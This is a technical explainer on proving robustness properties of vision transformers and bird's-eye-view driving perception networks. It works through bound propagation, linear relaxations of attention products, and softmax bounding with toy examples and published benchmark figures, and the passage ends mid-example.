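# Obstacles to verifying vision transformers and bird's-eye-view perception networks

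## How a bird's-eye-view network works and what it means to verify one

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about the output of a trained network. Testing runs the network on a finite list of inputs, whereas verification, which many papers call certification, covers every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one. If it succeeds, it proves that the output stays acceptable for the whole set. The first methods were developed for fairly small networks built from matrix multiplications and one simple switching function. Camera-based driving systems use larger and more unusual networks, which take in images from several cameras at once and produce a map of the surroundings as seen from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV). Many of these networks contain transformers, a design that was used in machine translation before it was adopted for image processing. The older proof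 methods can in principle be applied to these networks, but they give much weaker results because of a few specific operations.

### From six images to a map of the ground

A pixel in a camera image gives the direction to an object but not its distance, because the object could lie anywhere along a ray from the lens. A planner that has to steer around a parked van needs the van's position in metres. The oldest remedy, inverse perspective mapping, assumes that the ground is flat and that everything in the image lies on it. Parking displays use this method. In *Multi-camera Bird's Eye View Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Unger, Gosala and colleagues (2023) consider the resulting distortions too severe for self-driving and describe the neural networks that replaced it.

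A frame from nuScenes, the driving dataset that most BEV research uses, includes images from six cameras that together cover the full circle around the car. All six images go through the same image backbone, a network that turns each image into a coarser grid of feature vectors (lists of numbers that each summarise a patch of the image). The backbone may be a convolutional network such as ResNet or a vision transformer such as Swin. Image sizes vary a lot between designs. BEVDet, a widely copied detector, uses images of 256 × 704 pixels, while BEVFormer, which relies on transformers, uses 900 × 1600.

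Up to this point, the network processes each camera's image separately. The view transformation then combines the features from the six images on the BEV grid, a grid of cells on the ground around the vehicle, each holding a feature vector. Some networks predict a depth for each image feature and project the feature out along its ray. Others use attention to gather image features for each ground location. A common grid has 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre wide, and covers 100 m × 100 m. Unger and colleagues point out that a pedestrian fills less than one cell at that resolution. Finer grids increase running time.

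A BEV encoder, usually convolutional, then processes the grid much like an image, and one or more heads produce the outputs. A detection head outputs 3D boxes, each with a location, size, rotation and class. A map head labels each cell, for example as road, sidewalk or vehicle.

A lorry alongside the car may stretch across several camera images. A system that detects objects in each image separately needs hand-written rules to join the partial detections and resolve contradictions where views overlap. Merging the camera views inside the network avoids the need for these rules but makes verification harder. Once features from all six images share a grid, a proof about one cell may depend on pixels from several cameras, so it is safest to treat the six images as a single very large input.

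In 2023 Unger and colleagues described BEV perception as still moving from research into industry, with problems to solve before a manufacturer could run it across a fleet. By 2025 Gong, Wang and colleagues, in *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*, called it a mainstream paradigm and a bridge between perception and decision-making. Both papers survey published research, so they are only weak evidence of how widely cars on the road use BEV networks. Their use is less clear in end-to-end driving, where one network turns camera images into a planned path. Some models that plan do keep a BEV stage. NEAT, which Gong and colleagues review, produces a BEV map and a motion plan jointly. But the same survey still lists the integration of BEV perception with end-to-end driving as future work.

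### One transformer block

A transformer works on tokens, vectors that each stand for one image patch or one position in a feature map. It passes them through a stack of blocks with the same structure and different weights. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives the block in a form that suits verification. From each token xᵢ the block computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices Q, K and V:

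qᵢ = Q xᵢ (query),  kᵢ = K xᵢ (key),  vᵢ = V xᵢ (value)

It then compares every query with every key. The attention score of token i for token j is their scaled dot product, where d is the length of the key vectors:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Softmax turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to one, and the output of the attention step is the average of the values under those weights:

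pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),  yᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

Several of these attention heads run side by side. The block joins their outputs, multiplies by another matrix W, and adds the result to the original token. This is the residual addition. Layer normalization follows, then a small feed-forward network F that acts on each token separately, then a second residual addition and a second normalization:

x̂ᵢ = LN(xᵢ + W yᵢ),  outputᵢ = LN(x̂ᵢ + F(x̂ᵢ))

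Here yᵢ stands for the joined outputs of all heads. F is typically two matrix multiplications with a ReLU between them, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Layer normalization takes the entries of one token, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales with learned vectors γ and β (c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

Many vision transformers normalize before the attention and feed-forward steps and use a smoother function than ReLU, but their operations are otherwise the same. Additions and multiplications by weight matrices are easy to handle in a proof because they are linear. The other operations are nonlinear. The score sᵢⱼ and the product of pᵢⱼ and vⱼ each multiply two quantities that depend on the input. Softmax uses exponentials and a division, and layer normalization divides by a number that varies with the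 input.

### The property to prove

The standard problem starts from one concrete input x₀ that the network handles correctly, and asks whether small changes could spoil the answer. The set of allowed inputs is a ball around x₀:

C = { x : |x − x₀| ≤ ε in every pixel value }

The number ε is the perturbation radius, often quoted as a fraction of the full brightness range, such as 1/255. Every pixel may move independently within its band. For a classifier f with correct class c, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, write the requirement as a margin:

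h(x) = min over i ≠ c of ( f_c(x) − f_i(x) ),  prove h(x) > 0 for all x in C

This means the correct class must score higher than every other class for every input in the ball. The input x contains about 3.2 million numbers for six colour images of 256 × 704 pixels, and about 26 million at BEVFormer's image size.

A BEV map head fits this form reasonably well. Each cell is a small classifier, so the property consists of one set of margins per cell, up to 40,000 sets on a 200 × 200 grid, or fewer if only the cells along the planned path matter. A detector needs a more complex property because it outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, orientation and class, and the number of boxes can change from one input to the next. The property must specify which box counts as a match for which object. nuScenes matches them by the distance between centres on the ground and KITTI by the overlap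 of the boxes, as Unger and colleagues explain. The property must also require that, for every input in the ball, each match holds within some tolerance and no false box appears.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, raised the fair objection that the ball captures the wrong changes. A small camera shift or a change in light can alter many pixels by large amounts in a coordinated way. In their example with a handwritten digit, a brightened copy was further from the original (17.16) than a copy with random noise (16.02), although the brightened digit is plainly the same and the noisy one is harder to recognize. A ball big enough to include the brightened copy also includes pictures that nobody should expect a network to read. They proposed verifying over the settings of a transformation instead, for example all shifts and brightness changes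 within stated limits, and encoded the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. This changes the input set but leaves the rest of the verification method the same. Most of the literature still uses the ball, partly because it makes a simple benchmark.

### How the bounds work, on a network small enough to check by hand

Verifiers cannot run infinitely many images through a network, so they use bound propagation. They start from the limits on the input and compute, layer by layer, limits that every intermediate value must stay within. If the resulting lower limit on the margin is above zero, the property holds.

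A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Let the "image" have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, so that both range over [−1, 1]. The network computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  h₁ = ReLU(z₁),  h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

and gives the correct class a constant score of 2.5 and its only rival the score h₁ + h₂. The margin is m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum equals that one, again at most 2. So the margin never falls below 0.5 and the property is true.

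**Interval bounds.** The simplest method keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives the rules. For a sum, the method adds the lower bounds and adds the upper bounds. For an increasing function such as ReLU, it applies the function to both bounds. For a product, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of bounds. In the toy network, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2] and the margin lies in [−1.5, 2.5]. The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails. But the margin is −1.5 only if h₁ and h₂ are both 2, which no input can produce, because the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = −1. Interval bounds include this case because they don't record how h₁ and h₂ are related. Similarly, in the textbook's example, x lies between 0 and 1, and the method places x + (−x) in [−1,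 1], although it is always 0.

Interval bounds take roughly as much computation as running the network twice, and how loose they are depends on the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that the bounds can be quite weak on networks in general, but they obtained tight bounds on their own networks by including the bound in the training objective. The looseness measured on one trained model may therefore be a poor guide to the looseness on another with the same architecture.

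**Linear relaxation.** A better method keeps track of how each value depends on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, called theirs CROWN, and most current verifiers for large networks descend from it or its relatives. The idea is to enclose each nonlinear function between two straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The upper line then joins the two end points of the curve, and the lower line passes through zero with a slope a that the user may choose:

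a z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l),  with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is already linear on that range and needs no relaxation.

CROWN then works backward from the output. It starts with the margin written in terms of the last hidden layer and replaces each hidden value by one of its lines: the lower line where its coefficient is positive, the upper line where it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input remains. In the toy network l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper lines are z₁/2 + 1 and z₂/2 + 1, and both coefficients are negative:

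m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁

The smallest value of 0.5 − x₁ on the ball is −0.5. This improves on −1.5 because x₂ cancelled, but it is still not a proof. The remaining gap is at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the true value of h₂ is 0 but its upper line allows 1.

The choice of lower slope matters in deeper networks. CROWN sets a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which keeps the gap under the curve small. This choice, together with the freedom to give the two lines different slopes, raised the certified radius by 19 to 26 per cent over the earlier Fast-Lin method on the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. CROWN could also bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while the exact solver Reluplex could need several hours for 300 neurons. The method works for any function that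 can be enclosed between valid lines, so the main task in verifying a transformer this way is to find good linear bounds for products, softmax and layer normalization.

**Zonotopes.** A zonotope describes each value by a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Two values that share a noise term move together, and that is how the description keeps some relations. Linear operations are exact. An undecided ReLU scales its input by λ = u/(u − l), shifts it up by η = u(1 − λ)/2, and adds a fresh noise term with coefficient η to cover the error. Write x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂ in the toy network. Then λ and η are both 0.5, and

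h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃,  h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄

The margin becomes 1.5 − e₁ − 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₄, whose smallest value is −0.5, the same bound CROWN gave. In other cases, either method can give the tighter bound. The zonotope method works forward through the network and accumulates noise terms, so implementations drop or merge some of them to stay fast.

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can use **branch and bound**, which splits the problem and tries again on the pieces. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the usual split for ReLU networks, into one case where the input of a chosen ReLU is negative and another where it is not. In each case that ReLU becomes exactly linear, so its relaxation error disappears.

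The toy problem can be split into two cases by the sign of z₁. If z₁ < 0, then h₁ = 0, and the upper line for h₂ gives m ≥ 1.5 − z₂/2, which is at least 0.5. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁, and the bound is 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which still reaches −0.5 at the corner (1, 1), so this case has to be split again by the sign of z₂. The margin is exactly 2.5 − 2x₁ when z₂ ≥ 0 and 2.5 − z₁ when z₂ < 0, and neither falls below 0.5. The three resulting cases cover the whole ball, which proves the property.

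For the same network, a looser bound also reduces the perturbation radius that can be verified. At radius ε, the worst margin is 2.5 − 2ε, CROWN's bound is 2.5 − 3ε, and the interval bound is 2.5 − 4ε.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 | Proof succeeds for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Interval bounds | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | −0.5 | 0.83 |
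| Zonotope | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | 1.25 |

This network has one hidden layer and two neurons. In a deep network, each layer's bounds are computed from the already loosened bounds of the layer before it.

### Sound, complete, and what a failed proof means

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. All the methods above are sound because their bounds always contain the true values. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds, CROWN and zonotopes are incomplete, since they left the toy property undecided although it was true. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) presents branching as the standard way to turn such bounds into a complete method. The search can also stop early if it finds a counterexample. As *A Unified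 View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains, any single input gives an upper limit on the smallest margin, so one input with a negative margin disproves the property.

This affects how to read a certified rate, the share of test instances for which a verifier proved the property. Some of the remaining instances have real counterexamples, while others are robust but the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it. A low certified rate therefore does not by itself show that a network is fragile.

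Even a sound verifier's proof may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because the proof assumes exact real numbers and computers round. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network verified in exact arithmetic may fail once numbers are rounded. Some tools track the rounding error, which takes extra computation.

Complete verification is hard even for ReLU networks. With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases to check. Bollig gives the proof that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input meeting a given set of linear conditions, such as a counterexample, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Smooth functions are harder still, because a ReLU becomes linear after one cut at zero, but an exponential or a product stays curved however often the verifier cuts it. Each cut only shrinks the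 error, by an amount that depends on where the cut is made. Shi and colleagues built a branch-and-bound method for such functions that computes good cutting points in advance and stores them in a table. On a small network with sine activations, the method raised the share of verified instances from 4 to 60 per cent. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2023 and 2024. Branching therefore helps a great deal beyond ReLU, at least on networks of a few hundred neurons.

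Nobody knows whether a decision procedure exists for a general specification language over networks with sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Bollig shows that such a procedure would settle an old open question of Tarski's about arithmetic with exponentials. Softmax also uses exponentials. In his chapter on transformers, Bollig remarks that researchers have so far done little work on verifying them.

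## Products of two uncertain quantities in attention

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Both factors in each product depend on the input, so linear bounds cannot pass through either product without losing precision. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called this cross-nonlinearity in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, the first paper to verify transformers, and noted that feed-forward networks do not have it.

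Ataei (2026) argues in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the query-key product, more than softmax, makes attention hard to verify. For a single attention head whose tokens each vary within a given set, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time if the query is constant. If the query also varies and the tokens range over boxes, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. Practical verifiers therefore compute an enclosure of each product, and their results depend heavily on how tight it is.

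### Four planes around a product

Let x lie between a and A, and y between b and B. The surface z = xy over this rectangle is a saddle, and a linear relaxation needs one plane below it and one above. Since x − a and y − b are never negative, their product is never negative either:

(x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0,  which gives  xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

The other three pairings of end points work the same way. The four results are the McCormick planes:

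L₁ = bx + ay − ab,  L₂ = Bx + Ay − AB  (below xy)
U₁ = Bx + ay − aB,  U₂ = bx + Ay − Ab  (above xy)

The derivation also shows that the gap between xy and L₁ is exactly (x − a)(y − b). It is zero along two edges of the rectangle and largest at the corner (A, B), where it equals the product of the two interval widths, (A − a)(B − b). The gap for L₂ is (A − x)(B − y), which is largest at the opposite corner, (a, b), where L₁ is exact.

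A verifier that could use the higher of the two lower planes at each point would do much better. Let s and t be the fractions of their intervals that lie below x and y. In units of the product of the interval widths, the gaps between xy and the two planes are st and (1 − s)(1 − t). The gaps are equal when s + t = 1, and the smaller gap is largest at the centre of the rectangle, where both are 1/4. A single plane can be wrong by the whole width product, while the better of the two is wrong by at most a quarter of it. Averaged over the rectangle, the error is 1/4 of the width product for a single plane and 1/12 for the better of the two. The upper planes have the same maximum and average errors.

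For a numerical example, let one entry of a query satisfy 1 ≤ q ≤ 3 and the matching entry of a key −1 ≤ k ≤ 2. The widths are 2 and 3, so their product is 6. The upper planes are

U₁ = 2q + k − 2,  U₂ = −q + 3k + 3

At the centre (q = 2, k = 0.5), the true product is 1 and both planes give 2.5, an error of 1.5. At the corner (q = 3, k = −1), the true product is −3. U₂ also gives −3, but U₁ gives 3, an error of 6.

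An attention score is the sum of d such products divided by √d. If all query entries have width w_q and all key entries w_k, bounding each product with a single plane can produce an error of up to √d · w_q · w_k in the score. For heads of length 64, which are common (GPT-2 small has them), and widths of 0.5, the score could be off by 2, or by 0.5 with the better of two planes. Softmax then exponentiates the score, so an error of 2 becomes a factor of 7.4.

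The product of attention weights and values is not divided by √d, so its error is not reduced that way. Suppose a token attends to 100 others, each weight has an interval of width 0.02, and all the values lie in one interval of width 0.5. The planes that bound the products can be off by a total of 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1. The true output is an average of the values, so it stays within their interval, which is only 0.5 wide.

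In the first layer, the widths of the query and key intervals are proportional to the perturbation radius ε, so halving ε cuts the error of their product to a quarter. In later layers, if earlier relaxations have made both intervals twice as wide as they should be, the product error is four times as large.

### Single planes, computed forward

Shi and colleagues used one plane on each side, L₁ and U₁, and proved that no other plane has a smaller average gap over the rectangle. L₂ and U₂ have the same average gap, and the paper adopts the first pair. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks had searched for such planes by gradient descent, which would be slow for the huge number of products in attention. The closed formulas need only a few arithmetic operations per product.

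The planes are useful because q and k are not free to roam over the whole rectangle. Suppose that a single pixel e, ranging over [−1, 1], drives both entries of the example:

q = 2 + e,  k = 0.5 − 1.5e,  qk = 1 − 2.5e − 1.5e²

The true product ranges from −3 to about 2.04. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 6, which the product can't reach because q = 3 requires e = 1 and k = 2 requires e = −1. Substituting the formulas for q and k into U₁ gives 2.5 + 0.5e, which is at most 3.

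The 2020 method does this for a whole attention layer, moving forward from the input:

1. For every entry of every query, key and value, it stores a lower and an upper linear function of the perturbed input.
2. It encloses each product of a query entry and a key entry between L₁ and U₁.
3. It substitutes the stored functions into these planes, choosing the upper or the lower one by the sign of the coefficient, as CROWN does.
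4. It adds the results over the entries of the head, which gives two linear functions of the input that enclose the score.
5. After softmax, it repeats steps 2 to 4 for the products of attention weights and values.

For the layers outside attention, the method works backward as CROWN does. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it uses the stored linear functions to express the bounds directly in terms of the input. A fully backward pass would track how each position depends on every other position at every layer. With n positions and m sub-layers, it would need on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices, compared with m²n for the combined method.

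Shi and colleagues measured the difference on small sentiment classifiers. They changed one word's vector at a time, within an ℓ2 ball that limits the length of the change. On Yelp reviews, the fully backward pass certified an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the combined method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds. A fully forward pass took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599. The forward pass takes absolute values of the network's weights at each step, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel.

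The saving depends on perturbing few positions, because the forward part stores coefficients for each one. This suits text in which one word changes, but in a camera image every pixel may change, so every token is perturbed and much of the saving is lost.

### Multiplying zonotopes

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, built their verifier, DeepT, on zonotopes. They extended the zonotope to ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls, which limit the total size of a change. For the pixel-wise ball, ordinary noise terms are enough. Multiplying two zonotopes that share the noise terms e₁, e₂, … gives

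(a₀ + Σ aᵢeᵢ)(b₀ + Σ bᵢeᵢ) = a₀b₀ + Σ (a₀bᵢ + b₀aᵢ)eᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼeᵢeⱼ

The constant and the single sum already have the form of a zonotope, so the verifier keeps them exactly. The double sum does not, because it contains products of noise terms. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) makes the general point that zonotopes can be added exactly but multiplied only approximately. The verifier therefore has to enclose the double sum in an interval, which it represents by shifting the zonotope's centre and adding a new noise term.

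A fast way to bound the double sum is to multiply the two totals of absolute values, (Σ|aᵢ|)(Σ|bⱼ|). The magnitude of the double sum never exceeds this product, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of noise terms. In the single-pixel example, the double sum is −1.5e², the fast rule bounds it between −1.5 and 1.5, and the upper bound on qk becomes 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5.

A more precise rule bounds each pair of noise terms separately. A square eᵢ² lies between 0 and 1, so −1.5e² lies between −1.5 and 0 and the upper bound drops to 3.5. For two different noise terms, the rule adds the coefficients of eᵢeⱼ and eⱼeᵢ, which may partly cancel, before taking the absolute value. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) state this bound as a lemma in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. With 1,000 noise terms, each score involves about half a million pairs. A zonotope verifier such as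 DeepT has to trade this extra computation against the looser bounds of the fast rule.

A verifier could also avoid the loss by giving each product of noise terms its own noise term, but the number of terms then grows quickly. According to *Matrix Zonotopic Attention* (2026), multiplying a matrix zonotope with L noise terms by a zonotope with h noise terms produces up to h + L + Lh terms. Two factors with 100 terms each would give up to 10,200 after one multiplication, and a transformer block has two multiplications in a row.

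### Mixing the two planes

L₁ and L₂ have the same average gap, but in a particular proof one of them can be far better. In the one-pixel example, U₁ gives an upper bound of 3, while U₂ becomes 2.5 − 5.5e, which reaches 8. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, concluded that the average gap is the wrong target. Whether a proof succeeds depends on the input with the smallest margin, which nobody knows in advance. They noticed that any weighted average of U₁ and U₂ is also a valid upper plane with the same average gap, so a verifier can choose the weights by gradient descent to suit the property being verified.

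Liu, Zhang and Zhao reached the same family of planes by another route. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call their method BuFFeT. It starts from the better of the two planes at each point, which is a bent surface, and writes it with a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

If U₁ is the lower plane, the ReLU is zero and U₁ remains. Otherwise the ReLU equals the difference and leaves U₂. The bent surface is tighter, but carrying it through many layers would multiply the number of pieces exponentially. BuFFeT therefore replaces the ReLU with its lower line αz, whose slope α is free between 0 and 1. A lower line is the safe choice here because subtracting less makes the upper bound larger. The outcome is again a single plane:

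U* = (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂

Setting α = 0 gives the plane from 2020, and α = 1 gives the other. The lower planes have the same form with their own α. In the one-pixel example, U* = 2.5 + (0.5 − 6α)e, so setting α = 1/12 removes the dependence on e and gives an upper bound of 2.5.

| Upper bound on qk when q = 2 + e and k = 0.5 − 1.5e | Value |
|---|---|
| True maximum | 2.04 |
| Best mix of U₁ and U₂ | 2.5 |
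| U₁ alone | 3 |
| Zonotope, precise rule | 3.5 |
| Zonotope, fast rule | 5 |
| Interval bound | 6 |
| U₂ alone | 8 |

The order of the methods in this table depends on the numbers in the example.

r-BuFFeT, one of BuFFeT's two versions, picks α by CROWN's rule for ReLU slopes, which here compares how far the range of U₁ − U₂ extends above and below zero. The paper's formula takes this range over the rectangle, where U₁ − U₂ always runs from −w to w, with w the product of the rectangle's two widths. In the example, U₁ − U₂ equals 3q − 2k − 5 and runs from −6 to 6. The two distances are therefore always equal, so any gain over the 2020 planes must come from a range computed differently in the code or from how the code breaks ties.

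o-BuFFeT treats every α as a variable and adjusts all of them together with Adam, a standard optimizer for training networks, to raise the lower bound on the final margin. It stops once that bound is positive. Every value of α between 0 and 1 gives valid bounds, so the proof is sound even if the search stops early.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers: transformers with one, two, three and six layers and the four-layer TinyBERT, each trained separately on Yelp reviews and on SST, a set of film reviews. The standard models left out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalization. Each classifier had 140 tasks, 1,400 in total, and each task was to find the largest provable radius when one word changes within an ℓ1 ball. The baseline was the 2020 method.

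With one layer, the three methods performed about equally on SST, and BuFFeT was slightly ahead on Yelp. The gains grew with depth. With six layers, the improvement was up to 1.8 times for r-BuFFeT and 3.6 times for o-BuFFeT, and on TinyBERT it was up to about 2.7 times. This is consistent with interval arithmetic, since tighter products in one layer narrow the intervals that the next layer multiplies. r-BuFFeT did worse than the baseline on some tasks with the six-layer Yelp model and with TinyBERT, and o-BuFFeT did worse on one task.

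The optimization is expensive. These are the average times per task on SST, in seconds, with two A6000 graphics cards:

| Model | 2020 planes | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Across both datasets, o-BuFFeT took between 33 and 97 times as long as the baseline. In one of the runs that Liu and colleagues plot, it started from random values of α and needed about 600 steps to overtake the baseline's margin. In another, the baseline failed and o-BuFFeT completed the proof after about 800 steps.

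The factors of 1.8 and 3.6 are best cases, and the typical gain is probably much smaller. On the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, o-BuFFeT improved the margin bound by only 0.46 per cent on average, while a better softmax relaxation improved it by 1.18 per cent and the two together by 1.61 per cent. Huang and colleagues also compared the same family of planes with the 2020 method. On three-layer models, the planes raised the mean certified radius by about 9 per cent on Yelp and 3 per cent on SST, but a query at one radius took up to 100 seconds instead of up to 21. The gain was consistent on Yelp, where mixing gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 cases. They also tried planes tangent to a curved bound, but these did less well, and on the one-layer SST model they did worse than the 2020 planes.

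### Errors with a common cause

Queries and keys come from the same tokens, so the errors in their products are related. Take a head of length 2 whose query is (e, e) and whose key is (e, −e), where e is a single pixel ranging from −1 to 1. The score before scaling is e² − e² = 0. A verifier that bounds the two products separately can only bound e² above by 1. For −e², the upper planes are 1 + 2e and 1 − 2e, and mixing them with any weight α gives a maximum of at least 1. The upper bound on the score is therefore 2, and the lower bound is −2 by the same reasoning. Changing α cannot tighten these bounds, because the loss comes from bounding each product separately.

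The fast zonotope rule, applied to each product, also gives ±2. The precise rule gives zero if it adds up the coefficients of e² over the whole head before computing any bounds. A zonotope can therefore preserve the relation between products within one score, but it loses the relation between scores because each score gets its own new noise term for the part the zonotope cannot represent exactly. The analysis then treats the errors in two scores that share a query as independent, although the same pixels cause both.

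Ataei proved more generally that any relaxation that handles one operation at a time, including linear bounds with optimized slopes, bounds the second-order terms by a sum of separate maxima, whereas the true error is the maximum of their sum. Ataei's alternative bounds the whole head at once with a conic program, a kind of convex optimization problem. On every head of GPT-2 small, it was tighter than CROWN both with and without optimized slopes, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These comparisons perturbed the normalized tokens that enter a single head, so they show how much looser separate treatment makes the bounds within one head. It is still open how much of that looseness a verifier could remove across a whole network.

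The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues preserves the products of noise terms by using polynomial zonotopes, which can represent them exactly. They tested whether the token that receives the most attention in the first layer stays the same under perturbation. On a small model, their certified rate matched the rate at which random sampling and gradient-based attacks found no change, at all six perturbation radii. CROWN's certified rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. Deep networks produce too many terms to keep, so the method keeps only the largest and merges the rest. Its bounds for later layers also rely on an error estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, so they are weaker than proven bounds. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method took about 2,700 seconds per input and certified 41 per cent of cases, while sampling and attacks found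 no change in 91 per cent.

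## Why softmax loosens the bounds

After bounding the query-key products, a verifier has an interval for each attention score. If it keeps only these intervals, it must allow every combination of scores within them, a set called the score box. The output of attention is an average of the values, weighted by softmax, so it cannot be lower than the lowest value. However, the standard way of bounding softmax can give a lower bound below that value.

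A BEV grid cell that attends to all six camera images, each with 16 × 44 features, has 4,224 keys. Suppose every score lies in [−1, 1]. When all scores are equal, each weight is 1/4,224, or about 0.00024.

### From scores to weights

The usual method breaks softmax into simple functions and bounds them one after another. These functions exponentiate the scores, sum the results, take the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply it by each score's exponential.

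| Step | Interval in the example |
|---|---|
| Exponential of one score | 0.37 to 2.72 |
| Sum of 4,224 exponentials | 1,554 to 11,482 |
| Reciprocal of the sum | 0.000087 to 0.00064 |
| Product, which is the weight | 0.000032 to 0.00175 |

The interval for the exponential is exact because the function always increases, but linear bounds are less accurate. For scores between −1 and 1, the upper line joins the end points of the curve and gives 1.54 at a score of 0, where the true value is 1. The lower line is a tangent, and the tangent that leaves the least area between the two lines drops to −0.19 at a score of −1. A negative bound is a serious problem because the verifier later divides by the sum of the exponentials. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) rejects this way of building softmax because the bound on the denominator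 crosses zero when the scores vary widely. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) fixes this for zonotopes by requiring the tangent to touch the curve at a score no higher than l + 1, where l is the lower end of the interval. The tangent then never drops below zero within the interval. In the example, it becomes 1 + s, where s is the score, and gives only 2 at a score of 1, where the true value is 2.72.

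The sum includes 4,224 of these errors. Its interval must also cover the cases where every score is −1 or every score is +1, even if the same pixels raise some scores whenever they lower others.

The reciprocal curves strongly over a range as wide as 1,554 to 11,482, so a linear upper bound on it is loose. At a sum of 4,224, the bound is 2.1 times the true value.

The product loses precision because the exponential of the key's own score is also a term in the sum. Interval arithmetic combines a numerator in which this score is +1 with a denominator in which it is −1. With only two keys, it would allow a weight of 3.69. Dividing numerator and denominator by the numerator avoids the conflict:

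pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)),  summing over all j ≠ i

For two keys, this form gives the correct maximum of 0.88. DeepT uses it, while the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues has the extra multiplication, as *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out. With 4,224 keys, the rewriting changes the upper end by only 0.2 per cent.

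In this form, the interval for each weight is exact because the weight reaches each bound for some choice of scores in the box. But no single choice brings all the weights to their upper bounds. The weights always sum to 1, while the upper bounds sum to 7.4 and the lower bounds to 0.14.

Suppose half of the values are −1 and the other half are +1. The interval method gives every −1 its largest possible weight and every +1 its smallest, which produces a lower bound of about −3.6. The true minimum over the score box is −0.76.

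Ataei proves that the upper ends of the weights add up to at most e^Δ and the lower ends to at least e^(−Δ), where Δ is the width of the widest score interval. Here Δ = 2, which gives limits of 7.4 and 0.14. These limits hold for any number of keys, so the large number of keys does not cause the loose bounds.

### Using the fact that the weights sum to one

DeepT explicitly enforces the sum-to-one constraint, which the 2020 method ignored. In a zonotope, the constraint becomes a linear equation between noise terms. Suppose two weights are

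p₁ = 0.5 + 0.3e₁ + 0.1e₂,  p₂ = 0.5 − 0.3e₁ + 0.2e₃

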